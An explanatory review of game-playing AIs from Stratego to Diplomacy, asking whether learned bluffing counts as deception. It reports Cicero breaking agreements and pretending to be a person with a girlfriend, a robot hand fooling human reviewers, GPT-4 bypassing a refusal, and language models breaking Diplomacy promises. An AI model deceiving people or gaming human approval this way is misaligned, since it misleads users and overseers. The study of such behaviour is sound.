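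The program also did worse in training without a gradually falling learning rate, a gradually weakening pull or the selection of informative moves. When the researchers replaced the setup network with random setups, learning largely levelled off. They didn't readjust the other settings after removing each part, so these tests show what mattered to this design but don't show that a strong program needs every part.

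### Comparing Ataraxos with DeepNash

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Main hardware | 1,024 nodes of Google's TPU chips for two to three months | 16 H100 graphics processors for a week |
| Estimated training cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

The cost of Ataraxos includes four days on four H100s to train its belief network. The cost of DeepNash is less certain, because Sokota and colleagues estimated it from 2025 prices and a DeepNash researcher's memory of how long training took, but the difference is too large for that uncertainty to matter much. Faster software explains part of the difference, but Ataraxos also needed only about one-thirtieth as many games as DeepNash.

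The two programs have never played each other. Sokota's team asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever was needed, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Indirect evidence strongly favours Ataraxos, since Niemeijer beat DeepNash but then won only one game in 20 against Ataraxos.

### Simpler self-play in other games

Both Stratego programs use *policy gradient* methods, which repeatedly shift a network towards actions that did better than expected. Many researchers had assumed that such general methods couldn't compete with algorithms designed for games with hidden information. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) describes how a group that included several of Ataraxos's creators tested this assumption. They compared both kinds of method in five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of noughts and crosses in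 which players can't see each other's moves.

These games have up to 30 billion states, which is still small enough for the researchers to measure exploitability. The networks trained with policy gradients were less exploitable than those trained with the specialised algorithms, and beat them head to head. This makes it less likely that Stratego was a lucky exception, though it doesn't show how exploitable Ataraxos is.

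*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) went further with an even simpler method. Generals.io is an online war game in which players move armies around a grid and try to capture the opponent's base, called the general. Players see only the squares they own and those next to them. They can feint on one side and attack on the other, or move an army out of the opponent's sight to attack from behind.

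The agent started from random play and trained only against its current self, without human games or past versions of itself. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost, apart from a small added reward for unpredictability. A random player almost never finds the enemy general on a full-size map, so the researchers first placed the two generals within a few squares of each other and gradually moved them apart. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

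Over two months on the game's public one-against-one ladder, the agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. The second result is weaker evidence, because an equally good player would do at least that well by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Turns last half a second, so some of the agent's advantage may come from speed.

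Straka and colleagues also found that one part of the network seemed to track where the enemy general might be. The network divides the map into 64 patches. After the armies had met but before the agent had seen the general, this part focused on the correct patch 32 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random guess. The researchers hadn't told the network to keep such an estimate, and they don't know whether the agent uses it to choose its moves.

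An earlier Generals.io program by two of the same researchers started by imitating expert players and also used extra rewards. The new agent beat it 22–1, and its one loss came from a connection failure. This shows that human games were unnecessary, but not that they were harmful, because the programs differed in many other ways.

### Obscuro and Fog of War chess

Obscuro handles a large amount of hidden information in another way. It plays *Fog of War chess*, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, explain that poker-style search would have to consider every position that might matter to what each player thinks the other thinks, and so on. Heads-up hold'em has at most about 1.6 million such positions,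 while Fog of War chess can have $10^{18}$.

Obscuro limits this chain of reasoning by dropping any position that it knows the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled out. It keeps a list of the positions that are possible given what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and samples a few hundred. It builds a small game tree from them, finds an approximate equilibrium with a form of CFR, extends the tree and repeats until it runs out of time. The search can find bluffs because the sample includes positions that the opponent might mistake for the real one. The dropped positions could matter, but the shortcut works well in practice.

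In August 2024, Obscuro beat the top-ranked Fog of War chess player 16–4. Equally matched players would get a result at least that one-sided, in either direction, about 1.2 per cent of the time. Obscuro had also won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength.

Unlike the Stratego programs, Obscuro didn't learn its game from scratch. It used the evaluation from Stockfish 14, a program for ordinary chess, to judge positions at the end of its search. Zhang and Sandholm tested how much this helped by replacing Stockfish's evaluation with a simple formula based on the pieces each side had left and the squares it could see. The normal version scored 82 per cent against the simplified one. But even with the simple formula, Obscuro scored 55 per cent against the previous best program, so its success came from the search as well as from Stockfish's evaluation.

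## Is a learned bluff deception, and does it require a model of the opponent?

The poker and Stratego programs learned to bluff without seeing anyone do it. Whether those bluffs count as deception depends on the definition, and under some definitions it also depends on what the program represents about its opponent. The betting game between A and B is small enough to try each definition on the same bluff, in which A bets 1 into a pot of 1 with a weak hand and B folds.

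Perolat and colleagues, who developed DeepNash, say that they describe its behaviour "in a way a human observer might naturally interpret it", using terms like "deception" and "bluffing". According to Popular Science's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*, the researchers also thought these terms might refer to mental states that DeepNash can't have.

### Definitions based on behaviour

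*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some end other than the truth. Under this definition, a system can deceive without having beliefs or goals of its own. Park and colleagues are mainly concerned with risk, so they ask whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. One of their examples is a hand in which Pluribus made a large bet without the best cards and its opponents folded.

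Another of their examples shows how deception in this sense can arise without awareness of the victim. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human reviewers approved. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp. Park and colleagues point out that the program wasn't explicitly aware of the reviewers. Training reinforced whatever the reviewers approved of, much as CFR reinforces bets that make the other player fold.

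A wins the pot because B thinks A's hand may be strong, so the bluff also seems to fit this definition. But B only thought a strong hand was likely and never believed outright that A had one. Much of the disagreement about bluffing depends on whether a reasonable estimate of the odds can be a false belief, which the definition leaves open.

### Is a bluff a lie?

Most philosophers treat lying as narrower than deceiving. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional account, on which a lie must be a statement made in words or other conventional signs. The economist Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) similarly defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning is false. Under the rules of poker, a bet of 1 means only that the player puts in 1, so a bluff isn't a lie.

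Even a spoken untruth may not be a lie if nobody expects the truth. The philosopher Thomas Carson imagines two cynical negotiators who routinely misstate their limits, each knowing that the other does the same. Carson says a false "highest price" from one of them isn't a lie, because the context carries no guarantee of truth. Roy Sorensen disagrees and calls such statements bald-faced lies. A poker player who announces a pair of aces is in much the same position as the negotiators. Cicero, a Diplomacy program that negotiates in English, is arguably in that position too, although its human partners sometimes relied on what it told them.

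Deception doesn't require a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, to catch a thief. A bluff is still deception even when the rules allow it. *The Moral Poker Face* describes bluffing as a type of deception that is permissible in poker, where the players know it is part of the game. Their knowledge makes the bluff fair, but they can still be wrong about a particular hand.

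The traditional definition of deception is stricter because it requires the deceiver to intentionally cause a belief that they know or think is false. It isn't obvious whether a trained program can meet this requirement.

### What does the bluffer intend?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in terms of cause and effect. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

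This suggests a test in which researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin, normally at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one trained program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end, so it had apparently not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many different places did change its route.

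The experiment can mislead because behaviour also changes for other reasons. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the experiment implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

If B folds two-thirds of the time, A's bluff earns 1/3 on average and a check earns nothing. A would have no reason to risk a bet if B gave up the pot just as often after a check, so A intends B to fold.

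At equilibrium, B folds only half the time, and a bluff and a check both earn 0. Checking is therefore as good as bluffing even with no outcome guaranteed. The formal definition leaves out any outcome that isn't needed for the comparison, so the bluff has no intended effect compared with checking. This seems to be a weakness in the definition, since A's overall strategy still depends on B sometimes folding and sometimes calling.

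A finished CFR strategy is a table of probabilities that stays the same if someone changes how the opponent behaves, so it doesn't adapt in the way the test requires. The training process does, because if researchers reran it in a game where B gave up the pot just as often after a check as after a bet, CFR would learn to check weak hands.

Intending to make an opponent fold is also different from intending to give them a false belief. If B were replaced by a machine that folds at random two-thirds of the time, A's bluff would earn exactly as much as before, even though the machine has no beliefs.

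Ward and colleagues make intention depend on how the agent represents the world. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted but didn't intend to cause it that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. By the same reasoning, a program can intend to give B a false belief only if its representation of the game includes B's beliefs.

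### The opponent who knows the odds

Suppose B knows A's strategy exactly. When A bets, B correctly believes there is a one in three chance that A is bluffing. The table shows, for twelve typical hands, how much probability B gives to the cards A really has.

| A's hand and action | Hands | Probability B gives to A's real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, bets | 6 | 67% |
| Weak, bets | 3 | 33% |
| Weak, checks | 3 | 100% |

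Before A acts, B gives each of A's possible hands a 50 per cent probability. Afterwards, B gives A's real hand 67 per cent on average, so watching A brings B closer to the truth overall. If A never bluffed, the average would be 100 per cent. A's bluffs hide information, but they don't bias B's beliefs, because B expects three of the nine bets to be bluffs and three of them are.

Philosophers disagree about whether hiding information counts as deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan say that a person can deceive someone by preventing them from gaining a true belief. Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that this leaves the other person ignorant rather than mistaken. On the critics' view, A keeps B guessing without deceiving B.

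Sobel accepts that equilibrium would rule out deception if deception meant causing irrational beliefs. He defines it differently, by comparing the beliefs that an action causes with those that another available action would have caused. If A has a weak hand and checks, B knows that the hand is weak. If A bets instead, B's belief is the mixture

$$\underbrace{\left(\tfrac{1}{3},\,\tfrac{2}{3}\right)}_{\text{after a bet}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\underbrace{(1,\,0)}_{\text{after a check}} + \tfrac{2}{3}\underbrace{(0,\,1)}_{\text{false}},$$

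where each pair gives the probability of a weak hand and then of a strong one. Because betting mixes a falsehood into what B would have believed after a check, the bluff is deceptive, even though B has reasoned perfectly. Betting a strong hand isn't deceptive, since a check would have left B further from the truth.

Sobel's definition also covers a lot of concealment. In a game where a player can reveal everything they know, he counts revealing only part of it as deceptive. Someone who thinks keeping a secret is different from deceiving won't find his definition decisive.

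A bluff can win without changing the opponent's beliefs. If A has a strong hand three-quarters of the time, A should bet every hand and B should always fold. Because A bets every hand, B thinks there is a 75 per cent chance of a strong hand both before and after the bet. On Sobel's definition, whether the bluff is deceptive depends on what B would have concluded if A had checked, which A never does.

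Still, the equilibrium objection has two good replies. One is that B has to play each hand separately. When A bluffs, the probability B assigns to the truth drops from 50 to 33 per cent, and B may fold the better hand. Although B's beliefs are accurate over many hands, the bluff has moved them away from the truth in this one.

The other is that real opponents don't know the right frequencies. Nobody has calculated an exact equilibrium for Stratego or for full no-limit hold'em, and DeepNash's opponents on Gravon didn't know they were playing a program. Suppose B thinks A has a strong hand behind 90 per cent of bets and is bluffing with the rest, when the correct figure for strong hands is 67 per cent. Calling then appears to lose 0.7 on average, so B always folds. A doesn't have to show a hand after B folds, so B may never discover the mistake.

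A still earns the usual 0.75 per hand, so in this small game A's strategy neither depends on B's mistake nor profits from it. Mistakes usually cost more in a larger game, where a player who misjudges the odds may call too rarely and also call with the wrong hands.

The equilibrium objection is therefore strongest when the opponent is ideal. The people who folded to Pluribus or attacked DeepNash's disguised Scout were not ideal opponents, and at least some of them seem to have formed false beliefs, so it's reasonable to call those bluffs deceptive in the behavioural sense. Whether they also meet the traditional definition depends on what the programs represented internally.

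### What the programs represent

Sobel argues that deception, unlike lying, requires the sender to have a model of how the audience will interpret an action. With CFR, a program can learn to bluff without an explicit model of this kind. Its regret totals reflect how B has responded to bets, but contain no separate record of what B believed or why B folded.

Pluribus comes closer to modeling its opponents' beliefs during play, because it tracks the probabilities that an ideally informed opponent would assign to its possible hands. It doesn't estimate what the people at the table believe, and it doesn't revise the probabilities when their beliefs differ.

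DeepNash doesn't list the hidden possibilities and assign them probabilities, and Perolat and colleagues say they didn't build an explicit model of the opponent. But the network does receive the types that each hidden piece could still be, for both players' pieces, so it has information about what the opponent can rule out. Self-play can teach it to act on that information without producing a statement such as "the opponent thinks this is my 10". The exception is the hand-written rule about Spies, which explicitly tracks something the opponent could infer.

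A network built without an explicit model of its opponent may still learn one. The Generals.io network seems to have learned to track the hidden enemy general on its own, but estimating what an opponent believes about one's own hidden pieces is a different task.

Ataraxos has a separate belief network, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces but not what the opponent believes. During search, the move network also plays the opponent's side, using only what that side could see. The simulated opponent can therefore respond to a Scout as if it were a Marshal. This lets Ataraxos find a bluff from the simulated opponent's bad response, without inferring what that opponent believes.

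### A model of itself

Ataraxos simulates its opponent as a copy of itself, both when it estimates where the hidden pieces are and when it predicts the opponent's replies. Sokota and colleagues say that the resulting values approximate those of self-play, whatever strategy the actual opponent uses. Ataraxos would therefore evaluate a position the same way against Niemeijer as against a beginner who had made the same moves.

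In self-play, the program learns only from its own behaviour, so any model it forms of an opponent starts as a model of itself. The researchers therefore used dropout to prepare the belief network for human opponents.

A player's model of itself can still be useful against other players. When DeepNash chased an 8 with a Scout, the human seems to have reasoned that only a 10 could safely do that. A copy of DeepNash could have learned the same response, because it follows from the ranks of the pieces and the disadvantage of losing one. Both players want to win under the same rules, so they have similar reasons to be wary of the same moves.

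When people have habits that don't follow from the rules, a program that models only itself misses chances to profit. In the betting game, A could earn 1 per hand instead of 0.75, a gain of a quarter of the pot, by bluffing with every weak hand against someone who always folds or by never bluffing against someone who always calls. These are opposite changes to the strategy, and training a program only against itself gives no advance information about which kind of person it will face.

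## Why did the strongest Diplomacy agents need human data?

Self-play was enough to master two-player Diplomacy. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA without any human games, and it beat top players of the two-player variant, France against Austria. They then applied the same method to the seven-player game, still without negotiation. The resulting agent did very well among copies of itself but poorly among agents that played like people.

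### DORA with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is hard to learn from scratch because almost all possible orders are useless. In one position from the two-player variant, only two sets of orders let Austria dislodge a key French unit, and the chance of picking either at random is about one in a million.

DORA uses two neural networks. On each turn, one proposes sets of orders for every player, and the other estimates the value of the positions that would result. Regret matching, the rule that CFR uses, then finds an approximate equilibrium among the proposals for that turn, and both networks learn from it. To find orders that the first network would miss, the program takes a promising set, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units and adds the best result to the proposals. This worked much better than adding random orders, probably because neighbouring units often have to act together.

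The human players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before 26 official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 per cent as France, the harder side. Its overall score, adjusted for luck, was 78 per cent. But a program trained only to exploit DORA won about 86 per cent of its games against the strongest version of DORA.

In the seven-player game, equally good players would each average one-seventh of the points, or 14.3 per cent. Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA against two agents trained on human games. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot improves on an imitation model by looking one turn ahead.

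| Single agent | Other six players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | A second DORA | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored a little below average against six SearchBots, when it should have done well if it were simply the stronger player. It scored above average against six copies of DipNet, but SearchBot did more than twice as well against the same opponents.

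The games between the two DORAs are the best clue to what went wrong. Their training differed only in the random seed, so there is no reason to think either was much weaker. Yet each did badly when it played alone against six copies of the other, so they seem to have learned incompatible ways of playing.

### A game with two good answers

Suppose Austria and Italy can attack Turkey together in the north or the south. The attack works only if both choose the same place. Success is worth 1 to each of them in the north and 2 in the south.

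| | Italy goes north | Italy goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Austria goes north | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Austria goes south | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going north together and going south together are both Nash equilibria, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Self-play will usually settle on one of them, and which one can depend on how training happened to start.

Now suppose the program has settled on going south, while people always go north. The program earns 2 with a copy of itself and nothing with a person. A person who joins a table of programs also earns nothing. More self-play won't help, because south is already the best reply to a partner who goes south.

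Going north or going south is a *convention* here, a shared expectation about how to play that works only if the other players hold it too. If a share $p$ of people go north, the program earns $p$ on average by going north and $2(1-p)$ by going south. It should go north when

$$p > 2(1-p), \qquad p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The rules of the game give the payoffs but not $p$. To learn that, the program needs information about people.

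Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, but in seven-player Diplomacy, allies constantly face choices like the one between north and south. They have to agree on where to attack, which unit will move and which will support it, and a support order has no effect unless it matches the move exactly. Bakhtin and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, although the researchers didn't identify which conventions DORA had learned.

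### Poker and Hanabi

Pluribus also learned a game for more than two players through self-play alone, and it still beat professionals. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, who built the Diplomacy program Cicero, suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that this may be because poker gives players few chances to cooperate. A raise can work without another player's support, so Pluribus had no allies to lose by playing in an unfamiliar style.

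Hanabi is at the other extreme because everyone is on the same team. Players hold their cards facing outward, so each can see every hand except their own. They try to build five coloured stacks in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player gives a teammate a limited hint, discards a card or tries to play one. A team can convey more with each hint by using conventions. For example, a hint about a card's colour could also mean "play it now".

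Sokota and colleagues trained a version of Ataraxos for Hanabi and tested it in 10,000 games for each number of players.

| Players | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 78% |
| 3 | 24.86 | 90% |
| 4 | 24.85 | 88% |
| 5 | 24.41 | 58% |

In these record-setting games, every player was a copy of Ataraxos. The copies had learned the same conventions, so each could interpret the others' hints. A person playing with them might misread those hints. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier Hanabi programs trained by self-play did poorly with human partners. Ataraxos might do better, but its scores with copies of itself don't measure how well it plays with people.

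### Staying close to human play

An agent can learn people's conventions by imitating them, but it also picks up their mistakes and usually plays worse than they do. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues tried to fix this by starting self-play from an imitation of human players. The resulting agent was much stronger than DORA, scoring 36.3 per cent against six SearchBots, compared with DORA's 11.0 per cent. But such an agent can drift away from human play during self-play, because nothing keeps it close. In the 2022 experiments, agents of this kind became worse at predicting human moves as training went on.

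*piKL* deals with this drift by making departures from human play costly. It changes player $i$'s payoff to

$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda \sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}.$$

Here $u_i(\pi)$ is the ordinary payoff, $\pi_i(a)$ is the probability that the player chooses the set of orders $a$, and $\tau_i(a)$ is the probability that a model imitating human players chooses $a$. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. $\lambda$ sets how strongly the player is penalized for departing from human play.

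If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best strategy under this payoff is

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected score from $a$. Suppose people go north 90 per cent of the time, but going south would add two percentage points to the player's expected score.

| $\lambda$ | How often the player goes south |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.001 | Almost always |

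The larger $\lambda$ is, the better another choice must be for the player to depart from human habits.

Training also pulled DeepNash and Ataraxos towards a reference strategy, but only to keep self-play stable. In Diplomacy, the reference strategy imitates human players and stays fixed throughout training so that the agent remains compatible with them.

Bakhtin and colleagues used an extended version of piKL to train Diplodocus. When the agent plans a turn, it models several types of player, from those who stick closely to human habits ($\lambda = 0.1$) to those who care almost entirely about their score ($\lambda = 0.0001$). Diplodocus itself plays with $\lambda = 0.0001$ after the first turn. It can therefore predict that other players will behave roughly like people without having to copy human mistakes.

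### The 200-game tournament

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different values of $\lambda$, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six human players and one program. The humans knew that one player was a program but not which one. The researchers paid them by the hour to discourage them from colluding for a better result.

The tournament also included DORA and BRBot, an agent that had learned the best reply to an imitation of human players. Each program played 50 games.

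| Program | Average score | Standard error | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 | 32 |

The ranks are based on Elo rating and include everyone who played at least five games. The highest-ranked human came second, with an average score of 25 per cent over 13 games. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The difference between Diplodocus-High and DORA is more convincing, at nearly three times its standard error.

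Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. One thought DORA misjudged what humans were likely to do. Another said it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. But the experts also criticised DORA's tactics, including blunders that had nothing to do with cooperation, so unfamiliar conventions probably don't explain all of its poor results. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, but they disagreed about which one, with one expert calling Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another calling it "very weak".

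DORA's failure doesn't prove that every agent trained without human data would fail. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, other attempts to train agents to cooperate with people they have never observed had some success in simple settings, but not in games as large as Diplomacy. An agent could also learn by playing with people, but those games would be human data in another form.

### How Cicero planned and talked

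Full Diplomacy adds negotiation, which makes the problem with conventions much worse. Two copies of a program could invent a code that works between them but that no human player would understand. Cicero, which Meta presented in November 2022, therefore had to learn English as well as human-compatible play.

Its developers had records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of these included conversations, with 12.9 million messages in total. The developers took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, already trained on internet text, and trained it further on these messages.

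A model that only imitates messages would write whatever a human player might write in the same position, whether or not it matched Cicero's plans. The team therefore trained the model to write messages that fit an *intent*, a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it is talking to. This required labeling each human message in the training data with the actions it implied. A second model, trained on games in which the players seemed to be telling the truth about their plans, produced these labels by predicting the players' orders from the conversation. The team couldn't rely on the orders that players later gave, because some players had lied or changed their minds.

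During a game, Cicero works as follows:

1. A version of piKL predicts what each player will do, based on the board and on what they have said to Cicero.
2. Cicero chooses its own orders as a reply to those predictions.
3. From the orders that the other player is likely to give, it selects the ones that would help Cicero most.
4. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of orders.
5. Filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would harm Cicero's position.

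Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, it plays its most recent plan.

Experts judged 93 per cent of the language model's unfiltered messages to be consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83 per cent for a model given the position but not the plan. The plans therefore influenced what Cicero said, though its messages did not always match them.

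Cicero played anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022. Over 40 games, its average score was 25.8 per cent, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Users were told that some games might include AI agents, but not which ones. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which may have helped Cicero's mistakes go unnoticed.

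### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to. Meta AI presented honesty as one of Cicero's tactics. According to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, the reasoning is that strong players lie less than casual ones because lasting alliances make more ambitious plans possible. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes Mike Lewis, one of the developers, as saying that Cicero is "designed to never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changes its mind.

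Park and colleagues disagree. They found games in which Cicero broke agreements, and one in which they say it made a commitment it never intended to keep. In another conversation, it pretended to be a person with a girlfriend.

Cicero's design allows all of this. Because Cicero kept updating its plan, a promise could be true when Cicero made it and false by the time it moved. Promises about later turns were even less reliable, because Cicero planned only the current turn and relied on a model that imitated human players for the actions in future ones. In a test, the filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65 per cent of them. Another filter blocked messages that would reveal too much to an enemy, so Cicero could also mislead by leaving things out.

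It is therefore hard to tell from a conversation whether Cicero meant to break a promise. Answering that would require a record of its plan when it sent the message. Park and colleagues' description is fair if the plan already contradicted the promise, while Lewis's is closer if the plan changed afterwards. The claim about a girlfriend is a simpler case, because it was false whatever Cicero was planning.

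Examples also can't show how often Cicero misled people. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in 24 new games. Each had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. A program extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with the orders players gave.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments |
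|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did with one another. Yet the human players suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. They knew a program was playing and became good at recognising it, which may have made them more suspicious. They were also poor at spotting lies, correctly identifying only five of those that other people told them.

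Only about half of the broken commitments that the detection program flagged were real, and it missed 29 per cent of the real ones. It checked only commitments to specific moves, so it couldn't catch a false promise of a long-term alliance or a lie about having a girlfriend. It also counted honest changes of plan as broken commitments. The comparison is still useful if the errors affected people and Cicero about equally, but it doesn't refute Park and colleagues' examples, because Cicero could deceive people less often than they deceived one another and still not be honest.

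Cicero's success depended more on its moves than on its messages. Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, though they held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games by chance. Cicero also finished with more supply centres than people did when they played the same countries. But it persuaded people to change their planned moves in only 10.9 per cent of its attempts, while human players succeeded in 21.1 per cent of theirs.

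Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, limiting what some of them could say. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, which could easily be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that what Cicero says over a game is "garbage" that doesn't reflect what it is doing. That goes further than the evidence, because his team rarely found Cicero breaking its commitments. The experiment also doesn't show that Cicero could have stayed silent with human players, who may be less willing to cooperate with someone who never answers.

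### Language models that play without special training

By 2025, general-purpose language models could play the full game without training on Diplomacy records. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave the models a written description of the board and a list of legal orders, then let them negotiate. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The score combined survival, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 41.2, and Google's Gemma 3 12B lowest, with 29.4.

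No people took part, so these scores can't be compared with Cicero's. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may play much better. The tested models also had plenty of human data, since they learned from human text, which probably includes discussions of Diplomacy.

Duffy and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge whether four models kept their promises. The share of promises broken ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 per cent for Kimi K2. These rates are not directly comparable with Cicero's 0.8 per cent, which is a share of all messages, most of which contained no promise about a move.

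Many of the broken promises may also have been mistakes, since a model that tries to help but writes an invalid order breaks its promise without deceiving anyone. The models broke promises to support another player's unit between 66 and 76 per cent of the time, and Duffy and colleagues found that they rarely used support orders and often got them wrong. Promises to stay out of someone's way, which require no complicated orders, were broken least often, between 10 and 30 per cent of the time.

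Some evidence suggests that negotiation affected how the models played. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on average. With messages, the gap was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 may have been reluctant to take territory from its allies.

Training on Diplomacy still helps. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model that learned from just 100 games and played better than DipNet trained on the same data. The model may have already learned from general text some of what DipNet has to learn from game records.

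### What people's games and messages taught the agents

These agents learned people's conventions from human data, which also helped them predict what people would do. Comparing Diplodocus with DORA gives good evidence that this mattered. Cicero also needed human data to speak English, which self-play would almost certainly never have produced.

The rules of Diplomacy give players a reason to mislead each other. Promises aren't binding, and a player who persuades a neighbour to leave a border unguarded may be able to take a supply centre. None of these experiments shows that the agents needed people to give them that incentive. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) makes use of the incentive by using Cicero's estimates of what positions are worth to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

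The way Cicero chose its final orders shows how the two influences can pull in opposite directions. It picked the orders $a$ with the highest value of

$$u(a) + 0.003\,\log\tau(a),$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected score and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human player would give those orders after the same conversation. Suppose Cicero has promised to stay out of Munich, and people in its position are ten times as likely to keep that promise as to break it. Breaking it then carries a penalty of $0.003 \times \log 10$, or about 0.007. If a win is worth 1, Cicero will attack Munich whenever that raises its expected score by more than 0.7 percentage points.

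In this example, imitating human data makes Cicero more likely to keep its promise, because people usually do, while maximizing its expected score makes it more likely to attack. The two influences aren't completely separate, because Cicero learned to estimate scores through self-play that stayed close to human play. Human messages also contain lies, and the invented girlfriend probably came from imitating the way people chat. One way to measure how much imitation contributed to the broken promises would be to train a second Cicero only on messages from players who kept their promises, and count how many promises it broke.

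## Does deception learned in one game carry over to other tasks?

Poker and Diplomacy reward players for misleading each other, so it isn't surprising that programs trained to win these games mislead other players. At least three things could carry over to other tasks, and whether the deception matters outside the games depends on which of them do.

Carrying over can mean three things. Researchers can run the same *algorithm* on a new game, training a new program from scratch. A single *trained network* can play several games. Or a *habit* can spread, so that a system that learned to mislead where misleading was rewarded also misleads in a task that never rewarded it. Worries about deceptive AI concern the habit. For example, a company that used a system to write its financial reports would care very much if the system had practised bluffing and then distorted the figures.

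### What the game programs can show

The same algorithms work in different games, but a network trained from scratch on one game has no habits learned from another. Sokota's team trained versions of Ataraxos for Stratego, Barrage and Hanabi, and Student of Games learned chess, Go and poker with one method. These results are a good reason to expect self-play to produce bluffing in other games where bluffing helps a player win.

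The poker and Stratego programs also can't reveal a habit of misleading outside their games. Pluribus can only fold, call or raise, and DeepNash can only set up and move its pieces, so nobody can ask either program a question and check whether the answer is true. Testing Pluribus on a betting game in which bluffing is never profitable, such as Kuhn's three-card game with a larger bet, wouldn't reveal such a habit either, because Pluribus would need a new blueprint for that game, and computing it would teach the program not to bluff.

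DeepMind's XLand agents come closer to a real test, because one network had to play many games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how they learned, without human demonstrations, in automatically generated 3D worlds and multiplayer games. Each generation of agents started by learning from the best agent of the previous one. The final agents could play many games they had never trained on.

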